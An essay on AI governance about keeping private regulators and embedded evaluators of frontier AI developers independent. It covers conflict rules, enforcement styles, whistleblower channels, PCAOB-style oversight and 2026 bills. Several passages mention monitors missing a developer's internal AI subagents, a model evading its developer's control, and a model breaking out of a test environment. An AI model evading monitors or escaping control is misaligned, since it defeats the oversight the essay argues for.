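When evaluators sell their shares in a developer, they remove a conflict of interest and the field loses almost nothing, because they can keep working as evaluators. Anthropic itself says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The rule should extend to partners and dependent children. A promise to give the shares to charity later shouldn't count as a sale, because the evaluator would still care what they were worth.

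Having to sell shares is harder on people who joined a developer early. They may owe a lot of tax on the sale, and a private company may restrict when they can sell. The US government lets its own officials who must sell for ethical reasons defer the tax if they reinvest in neutral assets, such as diversified funds. A law on AI regulators could do the same.

Embedded evaluators also learn things that could move share prices, such as whether a developer's next model is late or unsafe. Coefficient Giving bans all its staff from trading in companies on a restricted list, but its rules on personal investments don't cover index funds. A private regulator could adopt a similar list covering every frontier developer and its main suppliers. Banning index funds would lose a lot of goodwill and add very little independence, because almost anyone with a pension owns a small part of the large technology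 companies.

#### Waiting periods

Waiting periods can apply to people arriving from a developer or leaving for one. A long wait on arrival excludes the people with the most current knowledge of the developer. If METR barred its staff from assessing a former employer for four years, then in December 2026 the only former OpenAI employees who could assess OpenAI would be those who left by December 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out. Much of what they knew would be out of date. A year seems more sensible, with a longer ban on judging any system the person helped to build.

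A ban on leaving for a developer makes it harder for an evaluator to recruit staff, because a talented 28-year-old may not want to give up the option of a job at OpenAI. The ban doesn't hurt the evaluator when someone leaves, since it was losing that person anyway. US law bars the senior examiner of a bank from working there for a year after leaving the regulator. An AI regulator could impose the same ban and pay people during that year. Paying five people $400,000 each would cost $2 million, about 1% of what Anthropic alone plans to spend per year, on average, on its arrangement with Accenture.

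Such a ban also protects developers, so it is one of the few rules on independence they might ask for themselves. An evaluator who has spent a year inside Anthropic with an employee's access would be a valuable hire for OpenAI. Anthropic therefore has its own reason to want evaluators to wait before joining a rival.

The patent study suggests that inspectors may favour any likely employer. Making evaluators wait a year before joining a developer won't stop all of them from doing the same, because a patient evaluator can wait that long for a large pay rise. Rotation and off-site review would reduce the favours each evaluator could offer in return for a job.

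#### Friendships

Evaluators can't sell a friendship, as they can shares, or suspend it for a year. Gyges points out that a financial auditor would normally count as conflicted after living with or dating someone at the audited company, and he doubts that METR could meet such a standard. The standard seems reasonable if it covers only the few people whose work an evaluation directly judges and the managers above them. Extending it to everyone a developer employs could rule out much of the field, since Anthropic alone has thousands of staff.

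An evaluator's staff could tell its ethics officer about ordinary friendships with people at developers. The officer would keep staff off their friends' projects without making the friendships public. Evaluators could also stop sharing offices with developers' staff, except when working on site. METR might find it inconvenient to leave a building full of people who understand its work, but it would lose no staff.

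## How can safety advocates cooperate with developers without weakening regulation?

Rules on evaluators' jobs, shares and friendships keep them at some distance from developers so that they don't become lenient. The opposite mistake is to make regulators and developers enemies, which is one reason Bova and colleagues oppose bounties. Hostility harms the safety advocates who work inside developers, because a manager who sees the regulator as an enemy may start to see any colleague who talks to it as disloyal.

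The worry is plausible, and it applies to more than bounties. As Bova and colleagues note, a reputation system that raises a regulator's rating for each violation it reports is a hidden bounty if good ratings win contracts. Vigilant incentives also give regulators reason to search hard, since they lose money for violations they miss, and developers may resent that just as much. Any regulator that can punish developers therefore needs a way to keep them talking to it, and other industries have tried several.

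### Persuade first, punish if that fails

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed that regulators begin with persuasion and become tougher only when it fails. They drew this as a pyramid with persuasion, the most used step, at the bottom. Above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties, suspending the company's licence and finally revoking it. If the company starts complying, the regulator moves back down.

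Suppose a private regulator finds that a developer's monitors miss some of the developer's internal AI agents. The regulator would first explain the problem and ask the developer to fix it. If the developer didn't, the regulator would send a warning with a deadline, then impose a fine, then restrict internal use of the model. Persuasion works because both sides know that penalties will follow if it fails, so it would work badly if the government were never willing to stop a powerful developer. A regulator should also skip the milder steps when the first failure could be a catastrophe.

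The theory relies on regulators and companies dealing with each other repeatedly. As an illustration, suppose a developer earns 3 per period by complying with a flexible regulator and 5 in a period when it exploits that flexibility. After that the regulator turns punitive for good, and the developer earns only 1 per period. If $\delta$ is the chance that the relationship continues for another period, complying pays when

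$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} > 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \quad\text{or}\quad \delta > \frac{1}{2}$$

A more forgiving regulator needs a longer relationship with the developer. If the developer could be forgiven by accepting one period without earnings, $\delta$ would have to exceed two-thirds.

Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the same conditions also encourage capture. A long relationship with plenty of discretion lets a regulator and a company learn to trade favours as well as trust each other. Rotating inspectors frequently makes favours harder to arrange but can also destroy trust. Giving each new inspector a full record of the developer's conduct reduces this loss of trust, because the developer still has a reputation to lose.

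In Bova and colleagues' model, a regulator that catches most violations doesn't need harsh penalties to deter them. The paper suggests that very effective regulators could be more forgiving, as long as developers still correct the violations they find.

Some of the best evidence on enforcement style comes from Australian nursing homes, where Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite compared compliance at inspections about two years apart. Compliance improved where inspectors openly disapproved of violations but treated managers with respect. It fell where inspectors humiliated managers and where they were merely tolerant and understanding. Inspectors were not assigned at random, so other differences between the homes may explain part of this. Still, the result is as much evidence against friendliness as a strategy as it is against hostility.

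Public confrontation can also work well. When the US workplace safety agency began issuing press releases about employers it had fined heavily, other nearby workplaces in the same industry committed fewer violations. The economist Matthew Johnson estimated in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) that one press release improved compliance as much as 210 inspections. But he measured violations, and a regulator of frontier AI also needs developers to volunteer information that inspectors wouldn't know to ask for.

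### Getting people to report their own mistakes

Aviation has long had a scheme for this. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A few weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided a crash after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

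The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a national reporting programme in 1975. It handed the reports to NASA the following year because pilots were reluctant to confess to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. The protection covers inadvertent mistakes but not crimes or accidents, and it excludes pilots found to have broken the rules in the previous five years.

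NASA has received about two million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity. That is good evidence that people will report mistakes if they trust the recipient. The number of accidents the scheme has prevented is much harder to estimate, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same decades. A change in the number of voluntary reports may also only mean that people became more willing to write them.

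A similar scheme could work for an engineer at an AI developer who notices that the monitors weren't running during a test. It would work less well for a company's deliberate decisions, because a developer may gain a great deal from releasing a model before finishing its tests, whereas a pilot gains almost nothing from descending too early.

The US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy is a closer precedent for companies. A company that finds its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid most or all of the punitive part of the fine. It may still have to pay back what it gained by breaking the rules.

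A simple comparison, again only an illustration, shows what such a policy needs. Let $F$ be the penalty when the regulator finds a violation itself, $q$ the chance that it does, and $F_r$ the penalty when the company reports first. Reporting pays when

$$F_r < qF$$

If the full penalty for a violation is $100 million and the chance of discovery is 10%, the developer reports it only if reporting costs less than $10 million. If the chance of discovery is 50%, the regulator can charge almost $50 million and still receive the report. A regulator therefore has to reduce the penalty very generously when its detection is poor, and can reduce it less when it is better able to find violations on its own.

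Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the audit policy if they had recently faced enforcement, and if disclosure gave them immunity. They later found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that regulators were justified in shifting inspections away from them. Regulators shouldn't reduce inspections of frontier developers too readily, because a developer could report trivial faults to avoid an inspection that would find a serious one.

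Cooperative enforcement therefore depends on the regulator having another source of information, such as inspections, the developer's own staff, or outside groups that see what the regulator sees.

### Adding a third party

In their 1991 article *Tripartism*, Ayres and Braithwaite described a way to keep enforcement flexible while making capture harder. They would add a public interest group to the relationship between regulator and company, such as a union at a dangerous workplace or an environmental group at a polluting one, and give it three powers.

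1. It can see all the information that the regulator has.
2. It has a seat at the table when the regulator and the company negotiate.
3. It can sue or prosecute the company under the same law as the regulator.

Each power makes the others useful. Without the information, the group wouldn't know that a lenient settlement had ignored a serious fault. Without a seat in the negotiations, it would learn about the settlement too late to improve it. If it couldn't sue, the regulator and the developer could ignore the group.

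The company now gains less from winning over its regulator, because the advocacy group can still act. The regulator also has a reason to stay honest, since an informed outsider will notice if it doesn't. The regulator can still begin with persuasion. A reasonable group will accept a good settlement, because going to court is slow and the group might lose.

Under the US Clean Water Act, a citizens' group can sue a polluter, but it usually has to give 60 days' notice first. The notice gives the polluter time to comply and the regulator time to act before the group sues. The group can't sue if the government is already diligently pursuing the same violation in court.

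#### Who guards the group?

A developer might capture the advocacy group through donations, jobs or flattery, just as it might capture the regulator. The group might also fail in the opposite way, by being so zealous that it rejects every compromise and takes every fault to court. The developer would then gain nothing by being open with the regulator.

Ayres and Braithwaite's main safeguard is to let other groups compete for the role. A group could lose its place to a tougher rival if it grew too close to the company, or to a more sensible one if it prosecuted pointlessly. Because all of a group's members could see the information, they could also expose their own leaders.

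Secrecy makes this much harder for frontier AI. No developer would let thousands of members of a campaign group read how it trains its models, and a government worried about theft wouldn't want that either. A workable version might give security clearance to a few people from each of two groups with different outlooks. They would serve fixed terms, follow the same rules on owning shares and taking jobs as the regulator's staff, and publish whether they agreed with each settlement. The rest of the public would have to trust them to some extent, which is a disadvantage compared with the original proposal.

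The groups probably shouldn't be existing evaluators. METR, for example, has the knowledge, but it needs developers' goodwill to get access and may want to become a licensed regulator itself. Consumer organisations, unions or universities would have less to lose by objecting, although they would need money to hire technical staff.

#### A monitoring fault under tripartism

The scheme might handle faults like the one METR found when Anthropic's monitors missed "subagents". If a licensed regulator had found it, the regulator would give the finding to the cleared members of both groups within a few days. All of them would then meet the developer, which might offer to fix the monitors in 30 days and keep using the agents meanwhile.

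One group might argue that the agents should lose access to sensitive systems until the repair is finished. The regulator could accept that condition or explain in writing why it was unnecessary. If the deadline passed without a repair and the regulator did nothing, either group could ask a court or a government body to enforce the agreement.

That last power should probably be narrower than Ayres and Braithwaite proposed. A group that could prosecute over any disagreement might delay a release for months over a judgment that honest experts disagree about. A safer rule would let a group act alone only when a developer had missed a deadline or a regulator had failed to give a reasoned decision. An urgent danger would need a faster route to the government, as it would for embedded evaluators.

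### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Developers' own staff are often the first to know about a fault. A public dispute over whether they can safely tell an outsider began in October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

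OpenAI told the press that three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The company also described a pattern of misconduct. The researchers replied on 8 October with posts and an open letter to the company's safety committees (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*).

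| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, the technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
| Balesni, who also worked on that investigation | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
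| Wang, who co-led work on arguments that models are safe | She accessed an executive's email | She had the access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes |

All three also denied being the source of a leak about OpenAI's Astra model. METR declined to comment.

OpenAI denies that it punished the three employees it fired for raising concerns or working with outsiders. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, each of the three had broken its policies more than once and the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. That wording seems to leave open the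 possibility that their work with the evaluator was part of the complaint. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote that OpenAI "strongly" agreed with the researchers' recommendations.

Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, perhaps because that would reveal the same secrets or intrude on the employees' privacy. The researchers' defence rests partly on what was normal at the company, which is hard to check. Even an employee with good motives can't be free to give an evaluator anything he likes, because the company's security depends on controlling some of its information.

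But the dispute can discourage staff from speaking even if OpenAI had good reasons. Korbak and colleagues wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If the rules are unclear, a cautious engineer's only safe choice is to tell the evaluator as little as possible. An embedded evaluator could then have all the access its contract allows and still miss what engineers would once have mentioned in casual conversation.

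The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR in November. OpenAI still has considerable control over what its employees can tell the public through evaluators, because there are limits on what Apollo may publish from conversations with staff.

### What California's law protects

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects some disclosures by AI developers' employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for making a protected report or use a contract to prevent one. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the report reveals either a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's safety rules.

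"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A researcher who thinks models are gradually becoming harder to monitor may struggle to show a specific danger that large, although such early warnings are among the most useful.

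Under the law, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would discourage other employees from reporting. Developers can still discipline employees for unrelated conduct.

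Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a concern, and show reports to officers and directors every quarter. Directors accused of wrongdoing don't see the reports about themselves. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law overall in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credits it with protecting internal reports and making developers tell employees their rights.

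SB 53 protects employees who report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, their superiors or certain colleagues with the power to investigate. For a regulatory market, the largest gap is that this list leaves out private regulators and evaluators such as METR. The law therefore wouldn't protect a disclosure to METR as such, whatever the facts of the dispute at OpenAI.

The California Legislature removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections while amending it. This leaves out embedded evaluators, because someone who works at a developer's office every day but is on another organisation's payroll doesn't count as the developer's employee.

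### What a protected channel needs

Most of the requirements for a channel from staff to a private regulator follow from the ways it could fail.

| How the channel could fail | What SB 53 provides | What a regulatory market would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| The employee tells someone the law doesn't recognise | Protected reports to government and inside the company | The licensed regulator as a protected recipient |
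| The regulator is captured and passes the name to the developer | A direct route to the attorney general | A copy of every report to the government, and loss of licence for exposing a source |
| The person who noticed the fault isn't on a safety team | Specific protection mainly for risk staff, with general whistleblower law for others | Equal protection for all staff, contractors and embedded evaluators |
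| The danger isn't yet clearly catastrophic | Protection for specific dangers and violations | Protection for honest reports of weak safeguards and misleading evidence |
| The developer finds another reason to dismiss the employee | A heavy burden of proof on the developer | Written reasons, reviewed by someone who can see the confidential evidence |
| Nobody acts on the report | Monthly updates on internal reports | A deadline for the regulator's reply, and a route past it |

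Anonymity alone isn't enough to protect staff who report safety problems at an AI developer. If only six people knew that a monitor had been switched off, an anonymous report about it would leave the developer with six suspects. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of hundreds of thousands, but a frontier safety team is tiny by comparison. Staff at an AI developer therefore depend more on protection from retaliation than on anonymity.

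The channel must also protect legitimate secrets, or developers will have a good argument for closing it. An employee should be able to share whatever is reasonably needed to explain a danger, through a secure system, with people bound to keep it confidential. That wouldn't cover copying the model or giving the training method to someone connected to a competitor. For everyday contact with an embedded regulator, the developer could agree in advance on what staff may discuss without asking. Employees who were unsure could ask a named official outside their management chain, who could answer within a day or two.

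An independent reviewer would have helped both sides at OpenAI. The company could have privately shown any strong evidence of misconduct it has to someone the public trusted, who could also have found out whether its reasons were a pretext. The reviewer shouldn't work for the evaluator involved, which might want to defend a helpful source or stay on good terms with the company.

A good reporting channel would also support softer enforcement. When staff can report safely, the regulator is more likely to discover a violation ($q$ in the earlier formula rises), so the developer has more reason to confess first. The regulator can then send fewer inspectors and trust more of what the company volunteers, although executives may see the channel as an invitation to disloyalty.

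Government will also need to see whether employees are reporting problems. From January 2027, SB 53 requires the attorney general to publish a yearly anonymised summary of the employee reports the office has reviewed. A low number of reports could mean that developers have few problems or that their staff are afraid to report them, and only interviews and surveys could show which.

### Should safety advocates stay inside?

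All of this assumes that people who care about safety will still be working at developers, but some of the best-known figures in the field think many of them should leave.

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer, addressed the essay *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* to researchers he had trained or influenced. Bengio (2026) argues that developers' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the claims that America must beat China, or that one company must beat the others, to keep AI in responsible hands. He also doubts that governments will regulate in time.

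The following month a coalition including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse Anthropic of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public while it races to build AI that improves itself. They also say it has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for regulation that suits it. The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) that it had also signed.

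The statement implies a serious objection to working for or with Anthropic, though it doesn't call for anyone to resign or for evaluators to end their work with the company. The objection is that respected researchers give a company credibility. A politician who sees that careful people work at Anthropic, and that METR has a team in the building, may conclude that a law can wait.

People who stay at AI companies have good arguments too. Bengio acknowledges that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Many also believe that less careful people would replace them, a view Benton (2026) reports among his former colleagues in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*. People who stay can also speak out. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI by Korbak and colleagues' count, signed a call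 to slow the development of the most advanced systems.

Everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Staff who stay keep large salaries and often valuable shares. Bengio runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and wants to recruit the people he is urging to leave. Some signatories of the statement lead or helped found other AI companies. These interests don't make anyone's argument wrong, but they are a reason for some suspicion of both the claim that staff can do more good from inside and the claim that they could do more good working with Bengio.

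The replacement argument depends a lot on the job. Someone who makes a model refuse fewer harmless requests is improving a product, and the developer would easily find someone else to do it. But if a person who insists on telling the regulator that a monitor has failed leaves, their replacement may keep quiet. Bengio's case is strongest against the product work. If everyone who insists on reporting failures left, regulators would lose their best sources.

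Leaving can be a powerful way to speak up, however. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 over the risk of human extinction, public attention to AI risk surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). Earlier researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly agreed (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). The resignation probably had more effect because some people who had stayed were willing to confirm what he said.

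Benton took a middle course by leaving Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent evaluator. He argues that politicians won't restrain AI development while only the companies can see its progress, and he wants to show that independent checks are possible. He brings METR recent knowledge of Anthropic, though he would need to avoid evaluating his own former work for a while.

Whether safety advocates help regulation by staying at a developer depends largely on whether they can tell regulators what they know. Those who use a protected channel to regulators make the developer easier to regulate, while those who may speak only to managers give it expertise and a good reputation but give the public very little. The rules on staff disclosure therefore matter more to this dispute than anyone's opinion of Anthropic or OpenAI, and the case for leaving gets stronger each time a developer further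 restricts what staff may disclose.

### Cooperating on facts without endorsing the company

Advocates outside developers can share test methods, investigate incidents and help repair faults without calling a developer safe or supporting its position on a bill. METR did roughly this when it agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about risk but criticised the argument for it. Evaluators could go further and refuse to let developers use their names in marketing or lobbying. They could also tell legislators directly what they couldn't see with the access they had.

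Voluntary agreements between developers offer another way to cooperate. Bova and colleagues suggest that private regulators could enforce safety promises that companies make to each other, in addition to the government's targets. This would make the promises more credible, because a regulator would probably catch a company that broke one. Before his dismissal, Balesni was working on a similar idea, an agreement between companies to ensure that frontier models can still be monitored.

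These agreements have two weaknesses. Benton warns that companies that jointly agree to restrain themselves could currently face antitrust claims, so the government may have to permit such agreements. Bova and colleagues also acknowledge that companies negotiating with each other have little reason to consider the harm to everyone else. Developers might agree to keep their models' reasoning readable because they all need it for their own safety work, but still reject a costly precaution that would mainly protect the public. Safety advocates can help write the agreement, but they should refuse any version in which developers promise to monitor their models only as long as legislators don't regulate them.

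## Who should license and check the private regulators?

A developer has no reason to complain about an approval it didn't deserve, so someone other than the regulator's customers has to detect a private regulator's bad work. Every design above relies on this. Vigilant incentives work only if the government discovers the violations that regulators miss. Assigned auditors need someone to assign them and repeat some of their tests, and rules on shares and job offers need someone to enforce them. A private checker would also need checking, so a public body has to do this.

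The closest precedent is the board that the US Congress created to inspect accounting firms after Enron collapsed. Its inspections seem to have improved audits even though companies still pay their auditors, but one large accounting firm obtained the board's confidential information by hiring its inspectors. No American AI law seems to give a public body comparable powers yet. A bill before Congress comes close, although it leaves the most important rules on independence to one political appointee.

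### What the public body has to do

The public body has six main tasks:

1. It sets the outcomes that regulators must secure, precisely enough to tell afterwards whether they did.
2. It licenses regulators, after testing whether their methods work and whether their owners and funders have ties to developers.
3. It reinspects developers, often without warning, to see whether a regulator's report was accurate.
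4. It investigates incidents, such as a model breaking out of a test environment, and works out whether the regulator should have seen the danger.
5. It publishes how well each regulator has performed.
6. It punishes bad regulators, with penalties ranging from extra inspections to the loss of a licence.

Setting outcomes is hard. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would make the largest American developers hire licensed IVOs. It sets the outcome as "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which it defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

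Suppose a regulator finds that a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would cost $50 trillion, which is an expected loss of $500 billion. The regulator should pass the model if it expects $2 trillion of benefits, and fail the model if it expects $300 billion. Two honest regulators with the same test results could therefore reach opposite verdicts, and the government would struggle to prove that a third regulator had been lenient.

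Reinspection can catch a careless regulator even when the public body repeats only a little of the work. Suppose a regulator reports fifty tests but skipped five. If the public body checks the raw records of ten tests chosen at random, it has about a 69% chance of picking at least one that was skipped. If the regulator skipped only one test, the chance is 20%, but it rises to 67% over five such inspections.

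### What Congress changed after Enron

Before 2002, American accounting firms mostly checked each other. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen in late 2001 and approved its quality controls around the time Enron, Andersen's client, was going bankrupt. Andersen had earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and $27 million for other work.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 tackled most of the channels of influence that would worry a designer of AI regulation.

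| Weakness | What the law changed | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors sold consulting to the companies they audited | Auditors can't sell audit clients bookkeeping, financial computer systems, internal auditing and several other services | Auditors can still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee agrees |
| Auditors grew close to their clients | The lead partner and the reviewing partner must step down after five years | The firm itself can stay indefinitely |
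| Managers hired the people who checked their accounts | A committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | The money still comes from the company |
| Auditors took senior jobs with clients | A firm can't audit a company for a year after someone from the audit team becomes its chief executive or finance chief | Auditors can move to many less senior jobs |
| Firms reviewed each other | A new board inspects them | The board keeps some of its criticisms secret |

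The new board, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), is a non-profit corporation outside the civil service. The SEC, which regulates American securities markets, appoints its five members and approves its budget. Only two of the five may be or have been certified public accountants, so the profession can't hold a majority. Most of the board's funding comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, based on their market value, so an accounting firm that dislikes an inspection can't cut off the money.

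Every year, the PCAOB inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. Its inspectors choose particular audits and read the records to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. The board can fine a firm, restrict its work or bar it from auditing listed companies.

### Did the inspections work?

The best evidence that inspections helped comes from foreign companies listed in the United States. Some countries let the PCAOB inspect their auditors, while others, including China until 2022, refused. Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups of auditors in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016). Those the PCAOB could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. The groups hadn't differed in this way before inspections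 began, so the inspections probably caused the difference.

The new rules also drove out weak firms. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011) that more than 600 small audit firms left the market, and that these firms were worse than those that stayed. Investors seem to have noticed the improvement. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett found in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020) that share prices responded more strongly to companies' earnings news after the inspections started.

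But inspectors still find a lot of bad work. They judged that auditors had lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because inspectors often pick the riskiest ones.

Secrecy has also weakened the system. When inspectors criticise a firm's overall quality controls, the law keeps the criticism secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in *Auditing the auditors* (2010) that clients didn't move toward firms with better inspection reports or away from those with worse ones. Clients had learned more about a firm's quality controls from the old peer reviews, despite their faults. An AI regulator's customers may not want a strict regulator, but legislators, insurers and businesses that use AI models would want to know which regulators do good work.

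Congress never broke the financial link between companies and their auditors. In 2011 the PCAOB considered making companies change their audit firm every so often, instead of only changing the partner in charge. Companies and accounting firms objected, the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 in 2013 to forbid such a rule, and the board dropped the idea. The European Union now requires most listed companies to change firms after ten years, though member states may allow extensions.

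Accounting offers some hope for a regulatory market in which developers keep paying their regulators, because inspections can improve the work of auditors whom clients choose and pay. But nobody has compared this system with one in which the PCAOB assigns the auditors, so we don't know whether inspections fully make up for the conflict of interest.

### How the checkers came under pressure

After doing badly in inspections, the accounting firm KPMG hired a PCAOB employee in 2015 who brought along a confidential list of the KPMG audits due for inspection. Over the next two years, KPMG obtained more lists from people still at the PCAOB, including an inspector who was looking for a job at the firm. KPMG staff used the lists to review the chosen audits and improve the records before the inspectors arrived. A KPMG partner reported the scheme in 2017, and the firm paid $50 million in 2019 to settle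 with the SEC.

The case shows that public inspectors need the same rules on jobs as private ones. It also shows that surprise inspections depend heavily on secrecy. If a developer learned which systems a public body was about to reinspect, the developer and its regulator could tidy them up first. The public body could choose its targets only a day or two ahead and tell very few people, so that nobody would have a valuable list to leak.

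The threat to put an accounting firm out of business becomes less believable as the number of large firms falls. Andersen's collapse reduced the "Big Five" to four. When KPMG admitted in 2005 that it had sold fraudulent tax shelters, prosecutors accepted $456 million and a promise of reform instead of going to a trial that could have destroyed the firm.

The same would be true of three or four licensed AI regulators. Suppose the government discovers half of a regulator's misses but acts on only one in five of those because it has few other regulators to turn to. The regulator then loses its payment for only 10% of its misses. By the earlier calculation, the vigilant payment would have to exceed ten times the cost of quality, even with no favours from developers. Smaller penalties, such as fines or a temporary ban on new clients, may deter carelessness better than revocation because the government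 would be more willing to impose them.

Politicians can also weaken a checker. The fee on listed companies had protected the PCAOB from the firms it inspected, but not from the officials above it. In 2025 House Republicans tried to use a budget bill to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the measure didn't belong in the bill. The SEC's new chairman then asked the board's chair to leave.

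### What the AI schemes of 2026 provide

The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in July 2026, and in September LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the independent audits, and describes this as the company's first endorsement of a federal audit mandate.

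California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 into law on 9 September 2026, after legislators removed the protection from lawsuits that had made earlier versions controversial. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. The law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six companies signed on 29 September, has no legal force. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the companies promised four layers of control: controls on the models, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest.

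The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice from July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to use independent external evaluators, with exceptions.

The table compares the four schemes.

| | FRONTIER Act | California's SB 813 | White House Accord | EU code of practice |
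|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the evaluator? | The developer, from licensed IVOs | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays? | Presumably the developer, which must "retain" the IVO | The developer may pay market rates | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer |
| Which ties does it bar? | Officials would write the rules, and a licence requires independence from the AI industry | The state must consider operational dependence, control over conclusions, and pay that depends on results | It defines none | Financial, operational and management dependence on the developer |
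| Who sees the report? | The government in full, and the public with redactions | It creates no duty to file or publish an audit | A committee of the developer's board | The EU's AI Office, and sometimes the public in summary |
| Who can remove the evaluator? | The developer can switch, and the government can revoke the licence | The developer, and the state can withdraw its designation | The developer | The developer |

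In all four, the developer chooses its own evaluator. The same arrangement led to false reports in Gujarat, so a lot depends on what the government can see and do afterwards.

#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give the government far more information than the other American schemes would. It covers developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. Each developer's IVO would assess the risks of models in internal use as well as released ones, with access to staff, systems and unredacted records. It would report at least every six months to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften a report before officials saw it.

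The bill would also make developers' redactions easier to challenge. A developer could remove trade secrets and security details from the public version but would have to justify each removal. Federal officials, or a state attorney general who had signed up to receive the reports, could call for a review of a redaction that looked too broad. The bill doesn't give the IVO the right to ask for one, although it would know better than these officials what the public was missing.

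Under the bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, which amounts to a power to order backchecks. But the bill doesn't require that a different IVO do the work. It also doesn't require backchecks on a random schedule, so an Under Secretary who didn't want to learn of problems could choose never to order one.

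The rules on losing a licence resemble vigilant incentives. If a model that an IVO approved turns out to have inadequate safeguards, the Under Secretary must revoke the IVO's licence unless the IVO had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair that the developer failed to make. An IVO therefore keeps its income by noticing dangers, whether or not the developer acts on them. It could also protect itself by recommending excessive repairs, though a developer that tired of this could move to another IVO.

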